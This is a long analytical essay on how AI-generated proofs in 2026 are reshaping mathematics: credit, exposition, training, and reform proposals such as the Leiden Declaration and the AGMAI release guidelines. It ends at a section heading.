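AI could also help courts understand what people are arguing. According to Kyrou, Australia's Federal Court is investigating tools that would turn material from people without lawyers into a coherent, chronological statement of their claims. A judge can't answer an argument she can't find in that material. But Kyrou also reports that people without lawyers submit AI-written arguments citing invented cases, which judges then have to check.

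More detailed reasons would improve justification only if an official had checked them against the file and would change the decision if they didn't hold up. Suppose an official decides 30 benefit claims a day, spending 15 minutes on each and giving one line of reasons. AI then starts drafting a two-page letter for every claim, and checking a letter against the file takes her another 10 minutes. If she checks every letter, she can decide only 18 claims a day. If her office still expects 30, most applicants will receive detailed reasons that she has checked only briefly or not at all.

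To find out whether this is happening, an office could count how often officials change a decision after reading the draft reasons, or include a few unannounced test drafts that contradict the file and see how many officials notice.

The applicant also needs a way to reach someone who can reverse the decision. If she replies that the letter relies on another person's payslip, a chatbot might apologise and then restate the refusal. She would be better off with a one-line refusal and the right to a hearing.

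## What has automated proof done to the work of mathematicians?

Unlike someone who loses a benefit and has to trust that an official checked the reasons, mathematicians can often rely on a computer to check a formal proof step by step. But a correct proof doesn't train a student, and it may not show why a theorem is true. A large number of correct proofs can even drive people out of a field, as one mathematician found decades before modern AI.

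### How one man's theorems emptied a field

In the early 1970s William Thurston was proving theorems about *foliations* faster than he could write them up. A foliation divides a space into layers, rather like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. Some people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

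Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that plenty of interesting questions had remained, and he gave two other reasons for the exodus. His papers were hard to learn from because they relied on background that few readers shared and that he didn't explain. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed to prove theorems of their own to get credit.

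Thurston took a different approach to *three-manifolds*, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space from close up. He had proved a major theorem about them, but he put most of his effort into teaching other people how he thought. Every couple of months he sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and some seminars spent three weeks on a single section of the notes. At a 1980 workshop, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. He was slow to publish theorems he knew how to prove, which left some for others. By 1994 many mathematicians understood the subject, and it was thriving.

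Thurston published less than he thought he should have and lost touch with some of the later work. He could do this because he no longer felt a strong need to compete for credit, but a younger mathematician might not have had that choice.

Results can therefore arrive faster than a community can absorb them. In a hypothetical small field, the specialists can together read, simplify and teach 20 major results a year, and they prove 15. If a brilliant newcomer proves another 30 a year alone, the backlog of results that hardly anyone understands grows by 25 a year. Beginners then have more to learn before they can contribute, and fewer problems left to make their names with. Some choose another field, which leaves fewer specialists to absorb new results.

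Thurston's account rests only on his own memory of two fields. He also stopped working on foliations, which may have discouraged students as much as his theorems did.

### What AI proved in 2026

In 2026 AI began adding major results in many fields at once. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 about three were solved a year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI, although the 13 include a proposed theory of quantum gravity. The table shows five of the best-known results. Four are in Pagel's overview, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the fifth, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

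| Month | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | Disproved |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed | Disproved in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations for moving fluids can break down | They can |
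| October | Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast methods can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems | Proved |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, on how the prime numbers are distributed | Proved |

Mathematicians can sometimes build on such results quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that they used related techniques on other important problems within days of the unit distance result, and improved on the result itself within weeks.

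The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to learn from. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis and a broader version of it with Claude. The proof takes up about 17 million lines in the formal language Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. But nobody has read the whole proof, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would run past 250,000 pages. Almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they mainly lacked an explanation of why it is true, and they still do. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

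AI automated proof before other kinds of mathematical work partly because a computer can check proofs. Developers who want to improve an AI system by trial and error need to know which attempts succeeded. If the system writes proofs in Lean, they can let it try an enormous number, keep the ones the checker accepts and train it on those, without asking a mathematician. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, calls this "an effectively unlimited source of feedback for training" (quoted in Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). No program can tell as reliably whether a definition will be fruitful or whether a student has understood a lecture.

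Automatic checking only partly explains why companies chose mathematics, since just under half of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in 2026 came with Lean proofs. Companies also had commercial reasons. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, points out that the public considers mathematics extremely difficult, so success looks impressive, and that a company can give theorems away without losing any profit.

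### Theorems as currency

AI has become good at proving theorems, the work that gets mathematicians hired. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) sums up the profession's unwritten rules: definitions get no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems.

David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, offers his own career as an example. He thinks his most innovative work was a paper he never submitted to a journal, especially two definitions in it. Other mathematicians cited the paper, and a 700-page book filled in much of the missing detail. But his standing rose permanently because he solved a well-known problem, with one of those definitions as the key ingredient.

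It still made sense to reward mathematicians for solving problems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that solving a problem is the easiest way to show that work is both new and interesting. A hiring committee that can't follow an argument can still recognise that it settles a question others had failed to answer. In Weinreich's view, a paper also certified that its author fully understood a piece of mathematics.

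A paper no longer reliably shows how much its author understands. Weinreich describes an experiment by Ronnie Cheng, who gave an AI system called Danus the problem from a specialist paper he had finished but not yet released. Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper without having seen his. A committee reading either paper couldn't tell how much its human author understood. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, writes that a few months earlier, any one of that summer's big AI results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Qiu and colleagues predicted something similar in their model of contests, where scores stop revealing ability once AI can earn the points.

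### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Counting solved problems worked for a long time because the goals of mathematics tended to advance together. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) gives the example of a hard problem whose solution produces a new technique, after which researchers gather around the technique, train students in it and write textbooks. Mathematicians could reward the solution and expect the rest to follow. Terence Tao said in the lecture on which the essay is based that this "worked until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

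Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and putting it into textbooks in its best form, which is often not the original one. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, but the last two require many people to reach agreement, which takes years. Tao therefore expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with unread proofs piling up between the stages. He expects journals, prizes and hiring committees to work badly under these conditions because they are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

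Better AI writing would help with the third stage, but Tao thinks a proof can also read too smoothly. When a human author struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know to slow down. AI tends to make every step look equally easy. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain in frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

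This pile-up is visible on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and by August 2026 the site listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI wrote and checked, and that nobody is going to read them. Tao adds that no expert is willing to vouch for a substantial number of the AI proofs on such sites.

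AI-written proofs may also be harder to build on. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the possible *logical compression* they achieve. Roughly, an author compresses a proof by establishing a general fact once and reusing it instead of repeating the argument. AI-written formal proofs achieved 31% of the possible compression, while proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, achieved 73%. Among proofs that didn't use automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. The comparison probably favors people, because contributors to Mathlib have to meet its standards and revise their work. Still, a reusable fact is often what a field gains from a proof, and the AI proofs contained fewer of them than they could have.

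### What has happened to the people?

The data on proofs is much better than the data on mathematicians. Most evidence about careers is individual testimony, often given within days of a startling announcement.

Students are worried. In September, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and staff at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience reacted angrily, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). A student in Amsterdam feared having to find another kind of work, according to Folia's *Mathematics students on the AI revolution in their field*. Coda Story reports that Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, called language models an existential threat to the mathematical community.

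These statements express fear, but they don't show how many students have changed their plans because of it. Enrolment figures alone wouldn't show this either, because a fall might have little to do with AI. The United States lost about 200 mathematics PhDs in 2026 to cuts in graduate programmes, according to an essay by the number theorist Michael Harris in Boston Review.

Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, of the University of Toronto, stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. He stopped before any AI company hired him. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and announced the same day that he was going to OpenAI. Weinreich describes the move as academic leave to work on AI safety, while Quanta reports that he was leaving academia.

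Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, says a number of first-rate mathematicians have moved to AI companies, partly for the money and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". Other companies want mathematicians part-time. One offered Harris's department $185 to $400 an hour for about ten hours a week of helping to train an AI system. Several well-known people have moved, but that doesn't establish how much teaching or refereeing universities have lost.

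AI has also changed what people choose to work on. Alon has stopped trying to solve Erdős problems, seeing no point now that AI can solve them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes mixed feelings after OpenAI's model solved a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

Others have joined in, including Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and never finished his master's degree in mathematics. He became one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, where he discussed a proof with Tao, and people now write to him proposing joint work. He credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers, but says the proofs he writes are simpler and more general than the ones it gives him. So an enthusiast has taken up the Erdős problems even though an expert has left them, whereas few people took up foliations after Thurston's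 rapid run of theorems. It's not clear that enthusiasts can replace experts as teachers of the next generation.

### Why share a promising problem?

Mathematicians have traditionally discussed unfinished work freely, which is how students find problems and experts find collaborators. AI has made this riskier.

In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska began translating Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. They later opened the project to volunteers. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes how the company Math Inc. contributed in November 2025, then stopped communicating and finished the translation with its own AI. The volunteers had wanted to understand the theorem better and to write code that others could reuse; nobody had doubted that the theorem was true. They feared that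 nobody would do this work once the company declared the project finished.

Bessis did something similar with one of his own theorems, which he announced on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He later realised that claiming it had removed anyone else's reason to write it up. The sphere-packing dispute ended better, with Math Inc. giving the team credit and promising to help improve the code.

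The Navier–Stokes proof caused a more serious dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on September 1 and announced the proof a week later. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said its model had independently solved a preliminary problem by entirely different means. Scientific American reports that the final proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

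In a response quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. He thought mathematicians might stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. He also compared good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it renews.

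An invented example shows how the incentive to share work changes. A young mathematician has a 40% chance of solving a problem if she works alone. If she describes it at a conference, colleagues' suggestions raise that to 60%, but somebody else may solve it first. When the risk of that is 5%, sharing gives her a 57% chance of being first, so she shares. If AI raises the risk to 50%, her chance falls to 30%, and she does better to keep quiet. This is true whenever the risk is above one in three.

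A mathematician who keeps quiet about a problem loses less than she used to, because she can ask an AI system for suggestions instead, if she trusts the company that runs it. Her colleagues and their students lose more, because they never hear about the problem.

Mathematicians have been secretive before. Barak recalls that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs through equation-solving duels and kept useful formulas secret. Openness depended on how people earned a living then, and probably still does. But Tao described an incentive for secrecy and did not measure a change in behaviour, and two disputes can't show how many mathematicians have become more secretive. The openness of Bloom's website let van Doorn find collaborators, and also gave AI companies a convenient list of problems on which to test their systems.

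### Is anything of value being lost?

The mathematician Ben Green opened a meeting at the Royal Society in London by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Many of his colleagues would accept both points but disagree about what is valuable and how threatened it is.

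Collas thinks the product of mathematical work is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild for herself, and that theorems are only the "residue" of that work. Mathematicians use their understanding to choose which questions to investigate, and investigating them produces more understanding. An AI result doesn't complete this cycle, because nobody can invite the model to a seminar and ask why it tried one direction and not another. Collas fears that universities and governments will keep funding results, which are easy to count, and stop funding the years people need to absorb them, though he doesn't think a machine's proof destroys anything mathematicians already know.

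Harris agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, and he also wants to protect the way mathematicians work. He calls mathematics a gift economy, in which results don't count until everyone can use them, and one of the few remaining jobs that people do because they like it. He objects to the part-time AI work his department was offered because the company would own all the results. He also cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which excessive reliance on AI eventually destroys human knowledge. He thinks a more immediate danger for mathematics is that journals will collapse under a flood of plausible papers.

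Avigad wants mathematicians to take charge of AI rather than resist it. He directs an American institute that promotes AI tools, and would welcome AI's help with the great open problems. Yet he is unusually pessimistic about how mathematics will be funded. Universities employ mathematicians partly because some students enjoy the subject and partly because students in engineering, business and other fields need courses in it. If students in those fields learn to solve their problems with AI instead, their departments may stop asking for the courses. Teaching would then no longer subsidize research, seminars and doctoral training. Avigad takes little comfort from the survival of professional chess after machines surpassed human players, because chess, unlike mathematics, isn't a required school subject.

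Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, is more relaxed about change. He notes that proving theorems hasn't always been the most prized activity in mathematics, and that Euclid is famous today more for organising known results than discovering new ones. Nobles and royal courts once paid mathematicians, while Fermat worked in law. Barak expects teaching to remain important and thinks mathematicians can find new ways to support research. His examples show that mathematics can survive a change of patron, but not how many people lose their livelihoods during the change or whether a field can keep training successors until it finds new funding.

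Others think machines can do the proving without much loss. Rivera (2026), in *On the impact of AI on the mathematical practice*, distinguishes the profession, with its jobs and prizes, from the vocation of trying to understand mathematical structure. He worries about what the AI industry will do to the profession but doesn't expect the vocation to change fundamentally. Van Doorn compares doing mathematics to playing the piano, since people who like playing don't hire a machine to play for them.

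One reader replied to Rivera that mathematicians also want to attach their names to results, and that losing this could damage the vocation too. Many people also can't take six months' leave from their jobs to concentrate on mathematics, as van Doorn did. A vocation without a profession would probably survive among people with spare time or money, but it would offer much less to a student who needs a salary and a supervisor.

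### Disagreements about fact and about value

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, including whether AI can explain the results it proves. Barak expects it to find abstractions that make those results manageable, much as earlier generations compressed quantum mechanics into an undergraduate course. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose the definitions a field needs, though he wouldn't bet against one doing so. If AI can turn the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof into a course that graduate students can follow, much of the worry about unread proofs will look exaggerated.

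Mathematicians also disagree about whether people can fully understand a proof they didn't write. Tao wants to give more credit for digesting proofs. Weinreich replies that writing is an irreplaceable part of understanding, and that checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. He notes that Tao's own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample drew on AI-generated thoughts, and compares this to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws but has only carried messages. Van Doorn's experience of simplifying and generalising AI proofs counts against Weinreich's view, as does Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who asked AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it do the work. Neither can show whether someone who learned only from AI proofs would become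 a creative mathematician.

A third factual question is whether demand for mathematics courses will fall, as Avigad fears. University enrolments and job advertisements should show this within a few years.

Evidence can't settle the disagreements about value. Suppose AI explained every theorem perfectly and universities kept all their mathematicians. Avigad would have most of what he wants, and Rivera would have no complaint. Harris might still object if a few companies chose the problems and owned the tools. Weinreich certainly would, because he thinks doing mathematics is an end in itself and matters more than the solutions.

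If the explanations never came, an engineer could still rely on a theorem that nobody understands, just as people rely on a computer's multiplication without checking it. Someone who values mathematics mainly for its uses could accept this, at least where the uses are already known, but Barak argues that often they aren't. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, which later became the basis of public-key cryptography. Because such uses can take decades to appear, Barak thinks it would be unwise to remove curious people from research even if machines seemed to do just as well without them. He also thinks curiosity-driven research is good in itself, and admits that he is biased.

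## How are mathematicians trying to protect the rest of their work?

Mathematicians disagree about what AI threatens, but thousands have signed statements about how to respond, and several groups have proposed changes to hiring, training and publication. The best-known statement came before most of the famous results of 2026.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them, including Michael Harris, spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which they published on 2 June. The sixteen had very different attitudes to AI, according to *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (siliconreckoner, 2026), and they didn't call for a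 ban. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed the declaration. By August more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*.

Alper and colleagues list five things that mathematicians value and a threat to each.

| What mathematicians value | How AI threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs that give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible arguments with errors that referees struggle to find |
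| Named authors who take credit and answer for mistakes | AI output often fails to cite the human work behind it |
| Arguments that anyone can check without company-owned tools | Jobs and grants may go to people with access to the best AI |
| Shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can judge them |
| Understanding, in a community that chooses its own questions | Researchers may choose questions because AI can answer them |

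Many of the recommendations protect quality assurance. Mathematicians should disclose the AI and other software they used, give complete references and supply formal proofs where they can, so that referees have less to work out. Results should appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. This would keep experts in charge of checking, but also send more papers to referees who are already short of time.

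Two other recommendations protect public justification. Human authors should remain solely responsible for the correctness of their papers, so that someone is accountable for mistakes. Mathematicians should also help journalists and the public understand AI-assisted results, particularly in their own subfields, where few others can judge whether a result is important.

To maintain the community, Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to welcome newcomers from other disciplines and explain the field's standards to them. They also want public research laboratories that don't depend on industry funding.

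Mentoring gets much less attention. The word appears once, in a list of activities that the declaration also applies to. Alper and colleagues recognise that the threats often affect students and early-career mathematicians most, and that AI may disrupt how the profession hires and rewards people. But they don't recommend that departments give anyone time, money or promotion for training a successor.

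### Too conservative or too mild?

The mathematician David Bachman thinks the declaration does more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve its values. Bachman's *The Leiden Declaration* points out that mathematicians usually cite only the results they use directly. If an AI proof relies on a human theorem and a later proof relies on the AI proof, the later proof needn't cite the human theorem. Credit for human work would therefore fade even if everyone cited properly. Bachman would rather see mathematicians invent new forms of recognition than defend the old ones.

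He also complained that the declaration contained little about proofs too long for anyone to read, and imagined a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 10 billion lines. Five months later, mathematicians had a real proof that was 17 million lines long. Alper and colleagues suggest that professional societies might require a human description of an AI proof's central arguments, but they don't explain what to do with a correct proof that nobody can describe.

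Tasmin Chu, the Caltech doctoral student, thinks the declaration doesn't go far enough. In *Mathematicians need to act*, she urges colleagues not to work for AI companies, check proofs for them or accept their free subscriptions. The companies need mathematicians to confirm their results and lend them prestige, so refusing would give the profession some power. She would accept AI in a field whose members had decided together to use it.

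Chu is especially worried about training. Supervisors often start doctoral students on modest problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. AI is now good at these problems. If journals stop publishing such results because anyone can generate them, the easiest publishable result may be too hard for a beginner.

A boycott would have been more powerful before AI could write formal proofs. A company that has a proof in Lean doesn't need a mathematician to check the argument, although it still needs people to explain the result and judge whether it matters. A boycott is also hard to sustain when a few well-paid mathematicians can break it and do the work.

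### Judging people in conversation

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think "there is no button to opt out". In *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), they propose giving up "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove theorems first and use their publication lists to win jobs and prizes. Hiring committees would look instead for deep knowledge, judgement, independent vision and the ability to communicate.

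Committees would no longer judge candidates on papers alone. They would rely much more on talks, interviews and long conversations, and on letters from people who had spent a lot of time with the candidate. Etingof and Gerovitch say that interaction through mentoring and collaborative work should count too. A theorem proved with heavy help from AI would be worth as much as one proved without it, because the committee would be assessing the mathematician rather than the theorem.

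Etingof and Gerovitch propose similar changes for students. Oral examinations would supplement supervised written tests, and doctoral students would spend more of their time on seminars, live mentoring and blackboard explanations. A thesis could offer a new question, method or connection instead of the first proof of a result. This would partly answer Chu's worry, since a beginner could still learn from a modest problem that AI had already solved.

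They also propose a small research lab led by a faculty member. Students would discuss a problem and take notes, which the leader would give to an AI system. Each student would then study and check a different part of its response before the group discussed it. The ideas that survived would go into a shared document, which the group would keep revising. Training would again be a by-product of research, because the research couldn't go ahead until the students had understood something.

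Talks and oral examinations would probably be harder to fake with AI than papers. A candidate can have AI write her talk and can rehearse answers to likely questions, but she can't easily prepare for an hour at a blackboard with someone who keeps asking what happens if she drops an assumption. Video interviews are less secure, because she might be reading answers from the screen.

Talking to applicants would also take a lot of time. Suppose 300 people apply for one post, and two professors each spend 15 minutes on every file, for a total of 150 hours. Talking to every applicant for an hour would take the two professors another 600 hours. A department would more likely talk to 30 people, which takes 60 hours, and reject the other 270 based on their papers and letters. For most applicants, the publication list would matter as much as it does now.

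Conversation can also be unfair, because it favours quick, confident speakers over people who think slowly or are working in a second language, and some slow thinkers are excellent mathematicians. Letters based on close personal contact favour students whose supervisors are well known. Wouter van Doorn, the customer service worker who became a leading contributor to the Erdős problems website, built his reputation through written work that strangers could judge. Departments could reduce the unfairness by using several examiners and asking everyone a few of the same questions, but that takes even more time.

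Twenty-four other mathematicians met at Harvard in September and produced recommendations for doctoral training that they hope departments will use as a starting point, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Giving credit for explanation

In an October lecture, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao set out a broader aim for mathematics after "Math 1.0", his name for the era when proofs were scarce. In "Math 2.0", AI tools would help sustain the community of mathematicians and the understanding that others depend on when they apply mathematics. He warns in his slides that concentrating blindly on solving problems has become harmful.

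*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for the Netherlands, makes Tao's aim more specific. Brune and van Erven published it on 27 November for discussion at a workshop a week later. They want mathematicians to give higher status to digesting and communicating results. They also want human experts to make, and answer for, the modelling choices in high-stakes work such as testing vaccines. They think students should have regular contact with teachers and with one another, even if AI tutors improve. They hope AI will take over routine grading and leave teachers more time for students, though a university could instead use the saved time to give each teacher more students.

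The most detailed list of work that deserves credit comes from a second Harvard meeting, in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. They want hiring and promotion committees to recognise clear exposition, good questions, formalisation, community leadership and the upkeep of shared projects. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. A mathematician who had made real progress on a problem before AI solved it would still get credit for that progress.

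The group also proposes changing how mathematicians cite one another. A paper that uses a theorem would cite whichever account of it helps readers most, which might not be the first proof. Someone who turned an unreadable AI proof into a clear one could then earn citations for it. This is clever because it uses an existing reward, but it would also let people measure exposition by counting citations.

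If committees started counting explanations, applicants could have AI write them. This may be less of a risk for now because AI doesn't explain mathematics very well. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told The Washington Post in August that the top models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard parts. The next generation of models could overcome this weakness.

Counting would also undervalue the most useful work. Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject, and said that his Fields Medal made him feel freer to do it. A simple count would treat the book the same as a short blog post. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, tells this story in *If math is more than proof*. He wants universities to give credit for what he calls "motivated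 explanations", which show how somebody might have thought of an idea and may begin with a plausible attempt that fails.

Sanderson proposes that readers judge motivated explanations by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He admits that this test is less exact than checking a proof and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". A committee would have to read the work closely, which is probably good because it makes the reward harder to earn through quantity alone.

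Even a well-judged reward for exposition could harm mentoring, because of the same multitask problem. If a department rewards both theorems and expository articles, a mathematician who spends an afternoon with a struggling student loses time for work on either. The Harvard group's list of contributions that deserve credit doesn't include mentoring or refereeing, although the group does call for more support for students and young researchers.

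The idea of broader credit is not new either. At a 2023 workshop described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), the mathematician Shlyakhtenko urged colleagues to move from traditional measures of achievement towards more holistic recognition. The Harvard group was still asking for much the same thing three years later.

### Advising the AI companies

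In early August OpenAI invited about 40 people to its San Francisco offices to discuss what mathematicians would do once AI became far better than them at research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", about a future in which human expertise disappears because nobody has a reason to maintain it. He considered this unlikely but wanted the profession to act. Others imagined that mathematics would resemble software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or curating a museum of AI discoveries. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped organise the meeting, said there was no consensus and that the purpose was to talk.

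In September *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal OpenAI model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had asked some mathematicians about creating an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Gowers and Wood, are unpaid and have no power over any company.

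AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematics and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies do so anyway, the paper's advice depends on whether anyone understands the result. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual.

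When nobody understands the proof, AGMAI wants the company to do more of the work that mathematicians would otherwise have to do. It should:

- search for earlier work and cite it
- produce a readable version and, as far as possible, a formal one
- deposit the results in an archive that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, the running time and the estimated cost
- report how many similar problems the model failed to solve
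- help pay for people to understand the result.

These recommendations address the overload problem because they shift more of the work of checking and explaining to whoever produced the proof. The report on failures would also help outsiders judge what a model can do, since a list of successes alone can be misleading.

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The release shows how little an advisory group can do when a company rejects its main request, although the advice may have affected how OpenAI presented the results.

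Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, had expected some of this. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), he acknowledged that companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity, and that nine people couldn't represent all mathematicians. He joined partly because he had backed a statement, since endorsed by nearly 8,000 mathematicians, that called on companies to help solve the problem. He thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to talk when a company asked for advice. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had cared, and that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves.

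The Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October was closer to what Buzzi wanted. Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened it, and more than 750 people followed it online, according to Plus Maths. An official summary quoted in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) puts attendance at more than 300 and lists publishing, professional recognition and human understanding among the subjects. The same month, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences named education, independent verification and access to AI as priorities in a report quoted in Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

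### What has changed so far

The table gives the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Obligation it mainly protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Journal guidelines on disclosing AI use | Quality assurance | Adopted by many journals and publishers |
| Leiden Declaration | Quality assurance and public justification | Adopted by the IMU as a statement of principle |
| AGMAI's rules for releasing AI results | Quality assurance | Proposed to companies, which can ignore them |
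| Company money for understanding AI results | Community maintenance | Proposed |
| Hiring through talks and conversation | Mentoring and public justification | Proposed |
| Career credit for exposition and shared tools | Community maintenance | Proposed |
| Doctoral theses without a new proof | Mentoring | Proposed |
| Faculty-led AI labs for students | Mentoring and quality assurance | Proposed |

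The adopted measures take little effort. An author adds a few lines to a paper, or an organisation endorses a text. The proposals that would change who gets a job or a doctorate need agreement from departments and universities and take up professors' time. The Harvard group admits that many of its changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

The table contains no pilots, though a department could easily run one. One committee could rank a shortlist from the candidates' files while another ranked the same shortlist after long conversations with the candidates. A few years later, the department could see which ranking had better predicted who would become a good researcher and teacher. It would learn little about the people it hadn't hired, so several departments would have to pool their results.

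### Who would pay?

All these reforms assume that somebody will keep employing mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch think society will, partly because students will still want human teachers and universities change slowly. Some posts also depend on endowments given for mathematics, which universities generally can't spend on anything else. These are reasons to expect a gradual decline rather than a sudden one, but endowments mostly help rich universities. Avigad fears that other departments will stop sending students to mathematics courses, which would affect many more jobs.

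Etingof and Gerovitch also compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town maintains because it can't train firefighters after a fire has started. Nobody knows which mathematical expertise society will need next, and mathematicians keep their expertise only by using it. I find this a better argument for paying mathematicians than the number of theorems they prove. But a government can't use it to work out how many mathematicians it needs, and a finance minister may reply that AI could handle the emergency.

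AGMAI's proposal would bring in money from the companies, possibly a large amount compared with the cost of running the models. According to Chu, the computing behind the ten results that OpenAI announced last summer cost roughly $2,000. Even if each result cost that much, paying a mathematician for three months to understand and explain one would cost several times as much.

Company money could also influence what mathematicians study. AGMAI therefore wants existing non-profit institutions to decide who receives the money, and mathematicians rather than companies to direct the work of understanding. But if the money pays only for explaining AI's results, a young mathematician who needs a salary will have good reason to study a question AI has already answered instead of one she would have chosen herself.

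## Which protections have other professions used, and do they work?

Mathematicians' plans to reward explanation and mentoring are mostly untried, but medical schools have given doctors credit for teaching since the 1990s. Other professions make supervised practice compulsory, or punish people who sign work they haven't checked. Such schemes often change what professionals record, but it is harder to show that they improve teaching or checking.

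### Paying doctors to teach

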